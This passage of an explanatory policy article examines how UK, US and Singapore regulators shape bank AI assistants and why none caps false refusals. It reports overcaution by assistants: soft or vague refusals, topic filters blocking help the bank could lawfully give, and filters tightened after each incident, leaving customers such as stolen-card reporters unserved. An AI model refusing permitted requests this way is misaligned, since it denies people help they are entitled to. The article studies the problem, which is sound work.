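Individual customers can't sue a firm for breaching the duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. A customer who received a soft refusal and never learned that the bank could have helped is unlikely to complain.

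### Letting firms say more

The UK has also changed the advice boundary, which is one reason assistants refuse. Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to provide "targeted support" on pensions and investments. They can suggest a product or course of action to a group of customers with shared characteristics, without the full assessment of each person's circumstances that regulated advice normally requires.

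Suppose a customer with a large cash balance and no debts asks what people in their position usually do. Previously, a cautious bank might have programmed its assistant to give only general information. Under the new regime, a bank with the right permission can define a group of similar customers, prepare a suitable suggestion for them and check that this customer belongs to the group before offering it.

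This approach reduces refusals by making more answers lawful, so the bank doesn't have to accept more unlawful ones. It also changes which refusals are false. If a bank has permission to provide targeted support and has a suggestion ready for a customer, but its old topic filter blocks the question as "financial advice", the refusal is false because the bank could properly have helped. Banks that join the regime will therefore need to update their filters as well as their list of products.

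The regime won't help with most everyday requests, because it doesn't cover fee questions, card disputes or fraud reports.

### Control of the model

Banking supervisors can also influence assistants by telling banks how to manage the models behind them. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued what was for many years the main US guidance. They told banks to have people who didn't build a model test it, to compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and to keep monitoring it after launch. A bank that applied this approach to a guardrail would measure both kinds of error and repeat the tests when its traffic or model changed.

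US agencies revised the guidance in April 2026, and the new version reportedly excludes generative AI. If so, a conventional classifier that scores customers' messages might still count as a model under the guidance, while the language model that writes the replies would not. This division would be awkward because testing the parts separately can miss refusals that occur only when they run together, as the experiment with seven safeguards showed.

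Leaving generative AI out of this guidance doesn't exempt it from supervision. Banks still have to manage operational risks and oversee their suppliers, and an assistant's refusals can breach Regulation E or the UDAAP ban. But examiners would have less specific guidance to cite when they ask a bank how it tested its assistant.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would explicitly cover generative AI and apply to all the financial institutions it supervises. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess the risk of each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The institution would then match its controls on testing, fairness, human oversight and monitoring to that risk.

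An assistant that can freeze cards and send payments should rank high on all three. The bank would have good reason to test whether the assistant refuses legitimate requests, and whether it does so more often in Tamil than in English. But the guidelines would leave the choice of measures to the bank. A risk team focused mainly on fraud and invented answers could build thorough controls and still tighten the filter every time something went wrong.

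### Why nobody has set a limit

None of these laws, rules and proposals sets a maximum rate of false refusals or requires a bank to report its rate. New York City's two yearly counts come closest, but they measure transfers and repeat contacts rather than false refusals. Regulators could ask for more without much new technology, since reviewers would mainly need to read a sample of refused requests.

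A numerical limit would be harder to design well. Assistant B in the earlier example would meet a 1% cap on wrongful refusals while refusing one in ten stolen-card reports. A bank could also lower its rate by loosening the filter until too many harmful requests got through, or by replacing hard refusals with vague replies that reviewers might not count. A workable rule would need separate figures for each type of request, a definition of refusal that includes vague replies, and a check on how many harmful requests get through. It would also need to count a quick handoff to staff differently from a refusal that offers no other help.
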